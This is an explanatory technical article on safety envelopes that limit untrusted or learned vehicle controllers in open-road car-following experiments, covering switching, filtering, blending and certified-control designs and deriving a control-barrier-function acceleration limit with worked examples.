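# Safety envelopes for untrusted and learned vehicle controllers in open-road experiments

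## What a safety envelope does and why road experiments need one

A safety envelope is a small program that sits between a vehicle's driving controller and its throttle and brakes. It forwards the controller's commands as long as they keep the vehicle within a defined set of safe states, and limits or replaces them when they would not. Engineers use one when they cannot show beforehand that the controller is safe by itself, which is normal with neural networks and not rare with hand-written code. Most published tests on public roads involve car following on freeways, where the controller adjusts a car's speed behind another vehicle in the same lane.

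In December 2021 and January 2022, engineers from Vanderbilt University drove a Toyota RAV4 through Nashville traffic using a cruise controller that could not have handled traffic on its own. *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, by Gunter, Nice and colleagues, describes a controller that only held the speed set by the driver and received no measurement of the vehicle ahead. If the driver sets 30 m/s (67 mph) and the car comes up behind a truck doing 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. This controller would not brake for the truck, so a gap of 100 metres would close in ten seconds.

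The team placed a second program between this controller and the car. Twenty times a second, it calculated a cap, the highest acceleration that would let the car stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. It then sent the car either the cap or the cruise controller's requested acceleration, whichever was lower. On an empty road the request was lower, and the car held its speed. Behind a slower vehicle the cap was lower, and it could fall below zero, which braked the car. The car sometimes followed at less than two seconds, but it had no collisions.

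The cruise controller proposes the nominal command, and the car receives the executed command. An intervention is any moment when the envelope changes the nominal command. The controller was deliberately crude and could not react to other vehicles, so any slowing for traffic had to come from the envelope. The recordings therefore show the envelope's effect separately from everything else.

### Car following in a few terms

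The lead vehicle is the one directly ahead in the same lane. The space gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance to it, and the time gap is that distance divided by the following car's speed. A two-second time gap is 60 metres at 30 m/s and 20 metres at 10 m/s. Gunter and colleagues took their limit from the two-second rule that drivers learn. A forward-facing radar measures the space gap and the difference in speed between the two vehicles, and on the RAV4 it has a range of about 250 metres.

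Car following uses feedback control. The controller measures the gap and the speeds, computes an acceleration, then measures again a fraction of a second later and corrects. Commercial adaptive cruise control works this way. The Nashville cruise controller also used feedback, but only to control the car's own speed.

A trained driver also sits at the wheel in these experiments as a real but slow safeguard, ready to take over. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a fault and brake, a car closing at 10 m/s on the vehicle ahead loses 15 metres of following distance before it starts to slow, a quarter of the two-second gap at freeway speed.

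### Why nobody can vouch for a learned controller

An untrusted controller is one whose commands nobody has shown to be always safe, even if it drives well. Most learned controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. An algorithm adjusts the program's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a function from measurements to actions that no engineer wrote and that contains no readable rule for any particular situation.

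One example comes from CIRCLES, a research consortium that ran learned controllers on 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) lists the versions that came before the final one. The team trained them in a simulator in which the first car replayed speeds recorded on the same interstate. The reward in the earliest version consisted only of penalties for burning fuel and accelerating hard. The trained cars crashed, presumably because every second of driving added to the penalty and a crash ended the run, so an early crash scored better than a long careful drive. The second version added a penalty for gaps that were too short or too long, but the simulated cars still crashed. The crashes stopped only in the third version, which also counted the fuel burned by the 24 simulated human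 drivers behind the car and added up reward over a longer horizon.

The team could repair this fault because it appeared in simulation. Some states never occur in simulation or in the recordings, such as a motorcycle entering the gap just as the lead vehicle brakes, and the team cannot know what the network would do in them until one occurs. Engineers learn little about this from reading the network. Kuutti (2021) considers the opacity of such policies a significant barrier to using them in vehicles, and his remedy is to surround the policy with a rule-based "safety cage" whose rules engineers can read and check by the usual methods.

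A lot of test driving does not establish that a controller is safe either. On the last day of the CIRCLES test, 100 cars drove for at most about three hours, or 300 car-hours in total. By a standard statistical rule, *n* hours without a failure support, at 95 percent confidence, only the claim that failures occur less often than three times in *n* hours. For 300 hours, that is once in a hundred hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through failure-free driving alone would take about three billion hours. The count also restarts whenever the software changes, and the CIRCLES team changed something nearly every night during the test week.

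Some of those changes had nothing to do with the neural network. The controller was meant to act only on the westbound carriageway, and the first version of the software detected direction by checking whether the car's latitude was rising. In standstill traffic, noise in the satellite position made the latitude appear to fall. Jang and colleagues report that on the Monday of the test week, the speed setting defaulted to 59 mph when a car came to a full stop. This could have been serious in a car that obeyed its learned controller directly, but in the Rogues the setting was only an upper limit for the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which kept its own distance from the vehicle ahead.

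Hand-written controllers can be as untrusted as learned ones. FollowerStopper is a short set of rules for damping traffic waves, and researchers had used it successfully on a ring road. According to *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021), however, nobody had physically tested it above 8 m/s (18 mph), and its design might contain unexplored safety flaws. In a simulation from *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), a truck with a performance-first controller started 27.4 metres behind a lead vehicle, with both at 16 m/s. The truck broke its safe following distance because the controller braked too gently, even though it received the lead vehicle's speed by radio.

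### Why experimenters want it on the road anyway

CIRCLES targeted stop-and-go waves, the jams that form on busy freeways without an accident or roadworks when drivers overreact to one another's braking. In Tucson in 2017, some of the same researchers had put about 20 cars on a track and shown that carefully controlling the speed of one car could calm the waves for all the others. According to Vanderbilt University's *Friendship Fuels Innovation*, colleagues and people from the car industry then wanted to see the effect on a larger scale, which meant an open multilane freeway.

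Simulations suggest that the effect carries over. In one run with congested traffic recorded on Interstate 24, Jang and colleagues found that fuel economy rose 9.1 percent when 4 percent of vehicles used the learned controller. But the controllers smooth traffic by opening larger gaps, which other drivers can move into. How often they do so and how much of the benefit remains depend on real people, and a simulator contains only its designer's model of them.

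CIRCLES was able to run its controllers on the freeway by leaving safety to the stock cruise control. This let the team equip nearly 100 cars, where direct control of acceleration would have meant only a few. However, the learned controller could choose only a maximum speed and one of three gap settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces how much the controller can influence the car. For a learned controller to command acceleration directly, experimenters have to bypass the manufacturer's system and replace the protection it gave.

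### Runtime assurance and its history

That protection is generally called runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a controller's output while the system runs instead of proving the controller safe beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues describe a primary controller designed for performance and a separate mechanism that receives its command and the state of the system, then returns a safe command as close as possible to the original. The mechanism needs no information about how the primary controller works. Verifying the mechanism therefore gets no harder when the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they retrain the network. This removes the problem of the count restarting every night.

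The safe set contains only those states from which the car can go on avoiding the hazard. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not yet hit the wall but is outside the safe set because no command can now prevent the crash. In a more ordinary case, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if it is 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. An envelope therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, well before the car reaches the hazard.

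The engineering tradition goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when the system nears a limit. Such a scheme has also worked in aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system, added to the fleet in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published a practice for bounding complex aircraft functions in this way.

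Control theory has a compatible idea that dates to 1942, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a moving system never leaves a given set if its motion at the boundary never points outwards. Work in 2004 and 2007 turned this into barrier certificates, which prove that a system stays safe, and then into control barrier functions, which limit the system's commands to keep it safe. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied control barrier functions to adaptive cruise control with a minimum time gap, and a year later they and others tried the method on scale-model cars. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Barrier Functions* (Cheng et al., 2019) combined the method with reinforcement learning, so that the barrier kept the car-following system safe with high probability even while it was still learning.

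Full-size vehicles came next. The RAV4 drives began in late 2021, and *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) applied a barrier-function filter to trucks. *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (Gunter, Nice and colleagues, 2025) describes a second freeway test, which collected 1.17 hours of car following in congestion. Again, the car did not strictly keep the guaranteed gap, but it stayed far from any collision. *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) covers the combination that CIRCLES had avoided, a learned controller under a barrier function on a real vehicle.

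Two tests used a person as the untrusted controller. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a barrier-function system supervised a human pilot during F-16 flights and enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and position. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver on a closed skidpad was told to steer out of a marked corridor, and the filter often reversed the steering command near the corridor's edge. A person who is trying to break the limits tests a filter more harshly than a controller that only might break them, so this kind of test belongs on a closed site.

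### What falls outside the envelope

An envelope protects against the hazards its designers wrote into it. The RAV4's envelope covered one, a short time gap to the lead vehicle. It did not account for the car behind, which may already be too close when the envelope brakes, or for pedestrians, red lights or the next lane. Most such systems also don't check whether the car can still complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and the feasibility of single manoeuvres, so a car can satisfy all of them and still follow a command that makes its destination unreachable.

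Other drivers can also make a safe state unsafe without warning. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind the vehicle ahead, has a gap of two seconds. If a vehicle five metres long moves into the middle of that gap (a cut-in), the car is left with about 27 metres, or 0.9 seconds. No command to the following car could have prevented this, so the envelope can only open the gap again afterwards.

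The envelope adds hazards, since a program that can brake the vehicle can also brake when there is no danger. The designers of the F-16 system accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues advocate runtime assurance but call it "not a panacea", because it adds cost and components that can fail, and somebody has to verify the checker. They advise using a simple controller where one would do the job, and they want some confidence in the primary controller to begin with.

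Finally, an envelope relies on measurements and a model of the vehicle, and both can be wrong. If the radar misses a stopped car, the envelope computes no limit for it. The F-16's designers had to ensure that a failed navigation unit could not make the recovery system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Errors on the freeway are usually smaller, such as a speed estimate that lags by a few tenths of a second or brakes that respond late. But they are always present, and the proof that the car will stay in its safe set assumes that they are zero.

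## Choosing how the envelope overrides the controller

When a command fails the envelope's check, the car still needs a command to execute. The envelope can switch to a simpler controller, change the command to the nearest safe value, gradually blend in a safe manoeuvre, or reject any command that comes without evidence that it is safe. The choice affects how sharply the car brakes and how much software needs to be verified.

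### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor decides when a simpler fallback controller takes over from the high-performance one. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. According to Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, the Boeing 777 has a version of this architecture in which a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

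Deciding when to switch is the hard part. The designer has to know the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the vehicle safe, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the vehicle leaves that region. For example, if the fallback needs 40 metres to stop the car from 20 m/s and the monitor runs twenty times a second, the car travels one metre between checks, so the monitor must switch while at least 41 metres of clear road remain.

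Musau and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car with a monitor that computed, during driving, when to switch to a fallback controller. A learned controller steered while the speed was held constant. Twenty times a second, the monitor assumed the current steering command would stay fixed for the next second and computed a chain of boxes containing every position the car could reach. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, the fallback took over. The boxes overestimate the reachable area, so the monitor recomputed them in finer time steps until it reached its 25-millisecond limit. The one-second horizon was based on the time the car needed to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. The learned controller regained control only after 25 safe cycles, or 1.25 seconds.

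In simulation, the team ran four learned controllers 1,440 times on a track with six randomly placed cones, which none of the controllers had met in training. The car crashed in 93 runs. Of those crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with controllers trained to imitate recorded driving, and a longer horizon eliminated them. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs without cones, but this mostly reflects the fallback's driving, because the learned controllers were in control only about 9 to 26 percent of the time. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, and a car at 1 m/s covers a metre in the one-second horizon, so many steering commands appeared to end in a wall. Nobody had verified the fallback either, and Musau and colleagues concede that the car could enter a state from which every path ends in a collision.

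The track held only stationary obstacles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) extends the method to moving obstacles and to two cars racing. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021), Chen, Sun and colleagues tested a system called Simplex-Drive on lane changes in dense traffic. A reinforcement-learning controller drives, and the fallback rules out velocities that would lead to a collision given how the surrounding vehicles are moving. The team proved the switching logic correct and reported that, in simulation, the car always stayed safe without losing performance.

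Switching also lowers performance, because the fallback usually drives more cautiously and has to keep control for a while. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a Simplex controller for a wheeled robot kept the tracking error below 0.9 metres, but it lowered the average speed and had a dwell time of 12.45 seconds in safe mode. A shorter dwell lets the two controllers alternate quickly, and Nesti, Salamini and colleagues name this as a possible cause of instability in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Verifying the fallback in advance can also be a burden. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes that need by relying on checks at runtime.

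### Cutting the command back to the nearest safe one

A safety filter forwards safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, without using a second controller. If the filter governs several commands at once, such as steering and braking, the computer usually solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. If it governs only acceleration, no optimisation is needed. All the unsafe commands lie above a cap, so the closest safe command is the cap itself, as on the Nashville RAV4.

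To compute the cap with a control barrier function, the filter needs a model of how the car responds to commands, a function of the state that measures how safe the car is, and current measurements of the variables in that function. In car following, those variables include at least the gap and the speeds.

A filter can fail by computing a cap the car cannot obey. If a cut-in leaves a very short gap, the formula may require braking at 12 m/s² when the tyres can manage only 8. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* notes that standard barrier-function methods have difficulty guaranteeing compatibility with such hard limits. A filter also corrects the untrusted controller only as much as necessary. If that controller always requests more speed, the car ends up travelling at the edge of the safe set, where braking slightly late is enough to take it outside. The Nashville cruise controller behaved like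 this behind any slower vehicle.

### Blending in a backup manoeuvre

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* avoids both a sudden handover and the optimisation problem by averaging two commands:

executed command = (1 − λ) × nominal command + λ × backup command

The weight λ runs from 0, where the untrusted controller has full authority, to 1, where the backup has it. To set λ, the program simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the way. It also requires the manoeuvre to end in a state known to be safe. It then sets λ = e^(−β*h*), where β is chosen by the designer. When the margin is zero, starting the backup now would only just suffice, and λ equals 1. The safety proof depends on the vehicle executing only the backup at this boundary. λ falls as the margin grows. If β*h* is 0.7, λ is about one half, and a request for zero acceleration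 mixed with braking at 5 m/s² gives braking at about 2.5 m/s².

This design needs a model, a safety function and a backup manoeuvre, but not the safety function's gradient, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft with eight state variables. The backup in the F-16 tests of September 2024 was a level 180-degree turn. In one of the fourteen tests, the pilot tried to push the jet through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a floor at 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, and the backup never took complete control.

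The aircraft bobbed gently near the limit because λ kept rising and falling as the pilot pushed. The system also began to intervene relatively far above the floor. A more aggressive blending function would have reduced the bobbing, but the designers chose not to use one because the pilot would have lost more authority near the limit. For acceleration limits, they clamped the command instead of blending. The measured acceleration still overshot by fractions of a *g* because the aircraft's actuators behave in a more complicated way than the model.

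### Requiring evidence for each command

All of these designs rely on the software that interprets the sensors. Jackson and colleagues regard that software as the weak point in a self-driving car, because finding the road and the obstacles typically takes large neural networks that nobody has verified. Giving the monitor its own simpler perception does not solve the problem. For example, a monitor that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, might brake when a tenth of the points are close. It will then miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view, but a more sensitive setting makes the car brake for snowflakes. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can't be simple enough to verify and still catch real dangers without braking needlessly.

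Certified control leaves the interpretation of sensor data to the untrusted controller, which must submit a certificate of supporting sensor readings with each proposed action. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which to submit but cannot fabricate any. To drive ahead through snow, for example, the controller filters out the reflections from snowflakes and submits the remaining lidar points. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that no hole between neighbouring points is big enough to hide an obstacle of a given size. If the controller has wrongly discarded the reflections from a fallen branch, a hole remains and the monitor blocks the action.

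The team tested this on a tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the certificates in confetti and rejected those that left out the cables. The controller has 2,162 lines of code, most of them in two general-purpose libraries, while the monitor has 32, which the team proved correct by hand.

This kind of monitor can stop a car that is in no danger if a bug keeps the controller from assembling a good certificate. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. End-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands, are poorly suited to this scheme because their designers can't give a logical argument for why a particular command is safe.

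A rule that demands an empty stopping distance would also forbid ordinary car following on a freeway. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop, but a lead vehicle two seconds ahead is only 60 metres away. Jackson and colleagues did not build a freeway version, which would have to include evidence of the lead vehicle's speed, perhaps from a signed radar reading.

### One braking event under each design

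Suppose two vehicles travel at 30 m/s with 70 metres between them, ten more than a two-second gap requires. The lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² for four seconds, which slows it to 18 m/s. The untrusted controller in the following vehicle has failed and requests zero acceleration throughout. The envelope has to preserve the two-second gap. For simplicity, the measurements are perfect and the brakes respond at once.

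The fallback and the backup manoeuvre both brake at 5 m/s². The switching monitor acts when the ten spare metres are gone and returns control after 1.25 seconds. The filter allows the spare distance to shrink at a rate of at most half its current value per second. The blending envelope uses the formula above with the spare distance as *h* and β = 0.3 per metre. The executed accelerations, in m/s², are as follows.

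| Seconds after the lead vehicle starts braking | Switching | Nearest safe command | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −5.0 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.9 | −3.2 |
| 5 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.6 |

Under switching, the car does not brake for the first 2.6 seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s² within one control cycle. At 3.8 seconds, control returns to the untrusted controller while the car is still closing on the lead vehicle at more than 5 m/s, so the fallback has to brake again at 4.6 seconds. A longer dwell would remove the second jolt by keeping the fallback in control for longer.

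The filter begins to brake after 1.3 seconds and smoothly increases its braking to about the lead vehicle's rate. Blending gives a similar curve, but it brakes slightly even before the lead vehicle does, because an exponential weight never reaches zero. On a long drive, that light braking would gradually widen the gap. A larger β would reduce the light braking and make the later braking increase more steeply.

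Certified control's response depends on the evidence the controller submits. If the readings of the gap and the speeds are accurate, the monitor passes a request to hold speed until 2.6 seconds, as switching does. The monitor of Jackson and colleagues checks each certificate independently, so a version for car following would need a dwell time to keep the brakes from switching rapidly on and off. The design is more useful if the car's perception software loses the lead vehicle completely. The certificate then fails at once, whereas a filter fed by the same software would compute no limit and the car would not brake.

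### Computing cost and trusted code

For car following, the filter's cap takes only a few arithmetic operations, but predicting ahead takes more computation. On the model car's embedded computer, the reachability calculation averaged about 10 milliseconds, within a limit of 25. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* compares several monitors in a simulated highway benchmark. A Simplex baseline needed 12 milliseconds per step, and a simpler monitor that predicted a short way ahead needed less than a tenth of a millisecond. Blending has to simulate its backup manoeuvre in every cycle, so its computing time depends on how long the manoeuvre is and how detailed the model is.

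Any of these averages would fit into a cycle of 50 milliseconds, but a safety program also has to finish on time in the worst case. Musau and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary Linux, and it missed up to about 2 percent of deadlines in some configurations. Nesti and colleagues use a single chip to run the neural network under Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another. A small supervising program (a hypervisor) guarantees bounded delays for the monitor and fallback. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can treat that as a fault and switch to the fallback. They tested this on a rover and on an inverted pendulum, which falls over quickly when commands are late.

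The operating system therefore counts as trusted code along with the monitor. Switching adds the fallback controller to the trusted code, and blending adds the backup manoeuvre and the program that simulates it. A filter needs none of these additions, but all three methods depend on correct perception. This is a weaker assumption on a freeway than in a city, because car following needs little more than the gap and the relative speed, both of which a radar measures. This is probably a large part of why the published freeway tests use filters.

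### Checking layers in production vehicles

Some companies say they also place a separate checking layer around a learned driver. The descriptions below are their own and serve partly as marketing.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the vehicle's trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The model also outputs objects and road elements in structured form, which Waymo says makes this verification possible. This resembles certified control, although the post mentions no signed sensor readings. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The same post calls the layer "AI-based". A learned checker may catch more dangers than a short list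 of rules, but engineers cannot verify it line by line as they could a small program. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes or explains how the system chooses a replacement trajectory.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, because a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up.

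NVIDIA describes a more traditional division for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end AI system does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is a driver-assistance product, so a person still supervises it. NVIDIA describes the new S-Class similarly, but presents its architecture as ready for driving without supervision.

In text carried by SelfDrivingCars360, NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its Halos software as deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking. AEEmobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* also reports that rule-based functions monitor the AI models and keep them within defined limits. These functions are closer to the envelopes in the freeway experiments than Waymo's layer is. But in describing the CLA, NVIDIA doesn't say whether the classical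 system takes over completely, limits the learned system's commands or blends them with its own.

### Why road experiments mostly leave steering alone

A filter can limit steering too. *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one on a full-size car at a closed site. Once the car had reached a steady 6, 8 or 10 m/s, the computer laid out a virtual lane 3.5 metres wide around it. The driver, who could not see the lane, tried to steer out of it. The filter compared the driver's steering angle 200 times a second with a limit based on the car's lateral position and heading, and overrode the driver only when the angle exceeded that limit.

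The car stayed in the lane, with sideways acceleration below 2 m/s². At times it slightly left the mathematical safe set, because the model ignored delays in the steering and tyre response. This did no harm because the safe set was an ellipse that the team had fitted inside the true set of safe positions and headings to get a smooth function, so the car was still within the true set when it left the ellipse.

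Such errors matter more at higher speeds because the car reaches the lane line sooner. The test car was 1.8 metres wide, so it had 0.85 metres on either side when centred in the lane. If it drifts at an angle of five degrees, it reaches the line in about one second at 10 m/s, but in a third of a second at 30 m/s. Vörös and colleagues say that a filter for higher speeds would need to model the tyres and the flexibility of the steering system.

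The virtual lane also meant that the car did not have to detect a real one. Its position came from precise satellite navigation, whereas a car in traffic usually has to recognise lane markings with cameras and neural networks, which brings unverified perception back into the trusted code. A steering envelope that moves the car away from one hazard also needs data on what is in the space the car is moving into. An envelope that controls only speed can respond to a short gap by braking in the car's lane, which mainly requires tracking the lead vehicle.

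## Deriving the limit on acceleration

A freeway envelope's cap on acceleration comes from one function of the car's state and one rule about how fast that function may fall. The derivation shows what the envelope guarantees and the limits of that guarantee.

### A safety function for car following

The car travels at speed *v* and the lead vehicle at speed *vl*, with a space gap *s* between them. The designer picks a minimum time gap *T* and a standstill distance *s0*, which is the gap to keep once both vehicles have stopped. The safety function is the number of metres the car has to spare:

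h = s − T·v − s0

The car is in the safe set when *h* is zero or more. With the Nashville RAV4's values of *T* = 2 s and *s0* = 0, a car at 30 m/s has *h* = 10 m if the gap is 70 m and *h* = −40 m if the gap is 20 m.

One reason to include speed in *h* is that the envelope commands acceleration, which changes the speed immediately but the gap only later. If *h* were just *s* − *s0*, its rate of change would be *vl* − *v*, which does not include the acceleration command that the envelope has to limit. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023) shows that a rule based only on distance has to be differentiated a second time, which brings in the lead vehicle's acceleration, a quantity that range sensors measure poorly. The time-gap rule avoids this and is also stricter. As long as neither vehicle reverses, a car that obeys it never comes closer than *s0*, and at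 its current closing speed it would need at least *T* seconds to get that close.

### From the function to the limit

The gap changes at the rate *vl* − *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *u*, the acceleration command. Therefore

dh/dt = (vl − v) − T·u

The envelope requires that *h* fall no faster than *k* times its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

With *k* = 0.1 per second and 10 metres to spare, the car may use up at most one metre of its spare distance per second. With nothing to spare, it may use up none. Putting the first expression into the second and solving for *u* gives the limit:

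u ≤ (vl − v)/T + (k/T)·(s − T·v − s0)

The executed command is the smaller of this limit and the nominal command. Gunter and colleagues used exactly this rule in Nashville.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 25 m/s. At a gap of 70 metres, the first term is −5/2 = −2.5 and the second is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the limit is −2.0 m/s². The car has to brake even with ten metres to spare, because a closing speed of 5 m/s would use them up in two seconds. If a vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same 25 m/s, the second term becomes 0.05 × (−40) = −2.0 and the limit is −4.5 m/s². At 160 metres the limit is +2.5 m/s², and a nominal request for gentle acceleration passes unchanged.

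### Why the car stays in the safe set

Multiply *h* by e^(kt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(kt)·h) = e^(kt)·(dh/dt + k·h) ≥ 0

The bracket cannot be negative, because that is what the envelope's rule says. So e^(kt)·*h* never decreases, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt)

If *h* starts at zero or above, it never falls below zero, a property called forward invariance. The proof requires no assumptions about the nominal command, because a command below the limit only makes *h* larger than it would be with a command at the limit.

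*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general version from Nagumo's theorem, in which any function that is zero at *h* = 0 and increases with *h* can replace *k·h*. It also explains why the rule lets *h* fall. Earlier barrier conditions did not, which corresponds to *k* = 0 and restricts the car far more than safety requires. For example, if a car at 30 m/s is 200 metres behind a truck at 20 m/s, *k* = 0 requires it to brake immediately at 5 m/s² or more, while *k* = 0.1 lets it accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

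### What k changes

The proof holds for any *k* ≥ 0, so the designer has to choose *k* on other grounds. The table assumes *T* = 2 s, *s0* = 0 and a nominal controller with a target speed of 30 m/s. The second and third columns describe a long approach to a truck travelling at 20 m/s. The fourth gives the first command after a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead.

| *k* (per second) | Gap at which braking begins | Hardest braking behind the truck | First command after the cut-in | Time constant of recovery |
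|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 160 m | 0.7 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | 10 s |
| 0.5 | 80 m | 1.8 m/s² | −12.5 m/s² | 2 s |
| 2 | 65 m | 3.1 m/s² | −42.5 m/s² | 0.5 s |

Braking begins once the spare distance has fallen to the closing speed divided by *k*. With a small *k*, the car therefore brakes early and gently, while with a large *k* it gets close behind the truck before braking. Outside the safe set, *k* multiplies the size of the violation. A small *k* then gives moderate braking and a slow recovery, in which the violation shrinks to about 37 percent of its initial size in one time constant, 1/*k*. With a large *k*, the commanded braking soon exceeds what any tyres can deliver.

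Gunter and colleagues chose 0.1 after looking at values in earlier papers and at what drivers found comfortable. They think other values would probably also be reasonable.

A small *k* lets steady errors cause larger violations of the minimum gap. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, simulated a car on a road whose slope the controller did not know. They proved that the violation stays below *T* times the unknown acceleration, divided by *k*. For *T* = 1.8 s, *k* = 5 and slopes of up to 10 percent, the bound is 0.35 metres. When they varied *k* from 1 to 10, larger values gave smaller violations and harder braking. With the Nashville values, an unknown push of 0.3 m/s², roughly that of a 3 percent downhill slope, could hold the car as much as six metres inside its minimum gap. The error should be smaller where the car's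 own engine and brake controller corrects for hills.

### Following a vehicle that brakes

When a car is exactly on the boundary and the envelope keeps it there, *h* = 0 and the limit reduces to

dv/dt = (vl − v)/T

In this equation, the follower's speed is the lead vehicle's speed passed through a simple smoothing filter with time constant *T*. The follower's acceleration is a weighted average of the lead vehicle's past accelerations, with the most recent weighted most heavily. Under ideal conditions, a car that settles on the boundary never has to brake harder than the vehicle ahead did, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged.

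Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s with 60 metres between them, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops five seconds later. The follower brakes at 2.4 m/s² after one second, 3.8 m/s² after two and 5.5 m/s² when the lead vehicle stops. At that point the follower is still travelling at 11 m/s with 22 metres left between them, and it brakes less hard as it slows down.

The smoothing also damps traffic waves, but only slightly if they are slow. If the lead vehicle's speed swings up and down every 20 seconds, the follower's swings are about 85 percent as large. For a 60-second wave, the figure is 98 percent.

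Inside the safe set, the follower can brake harder than the lead vehicle by at most *k*²·*h*. With *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 10 m, that is 0.1 m/s². The excess becomes noticeable when *k* is large. In the earlier comparison of override designs, where the lead vehicle braked at 3 m/s², the filter had *k* = 0.5, began to brake after 1.3 seconds and peaked at 2.9 m/s². With *k* = 0.1, it would begin after 0.3 seconds and peak at 2.6 m/s². With *k* = 2, it would begin after 2.1 seconds and peak at 3.4 m/s², which is harder than the lead vehicle braked.

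### Choosing the time gap and the standstill distance

Published values of *T* are similar and come from rules for human drivers. One is the two-second rule used in Nashville. Xu and colleagues took 1.8 seconds from the "half the speedometer" rule, by which a driver at 100 km/h keeps 50 metres away. Molnar and colleagues used 1.67 seconds plus one metre in their simulations. At 30 m/s, these three choices require gaps of 60, 54 and 51 metres.

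A longer *T* makes the car's response gentler, since the deceleration on the boundary is the closing speed divided by *T*. It also leaves a larger gap that other drivers can move into.

The standstill distance *s0* hardly matters at speed, since two metres lengthen a 60-metre gap by only about 3 percent. But with *s0* = 0, the required gap shrinks in proportion to speed and vanishes when the car stops, so the envelope would allow the car to come to rest against the bumper ahead. An envelope for stop-and-go traffic therefore needs some standstill distance.

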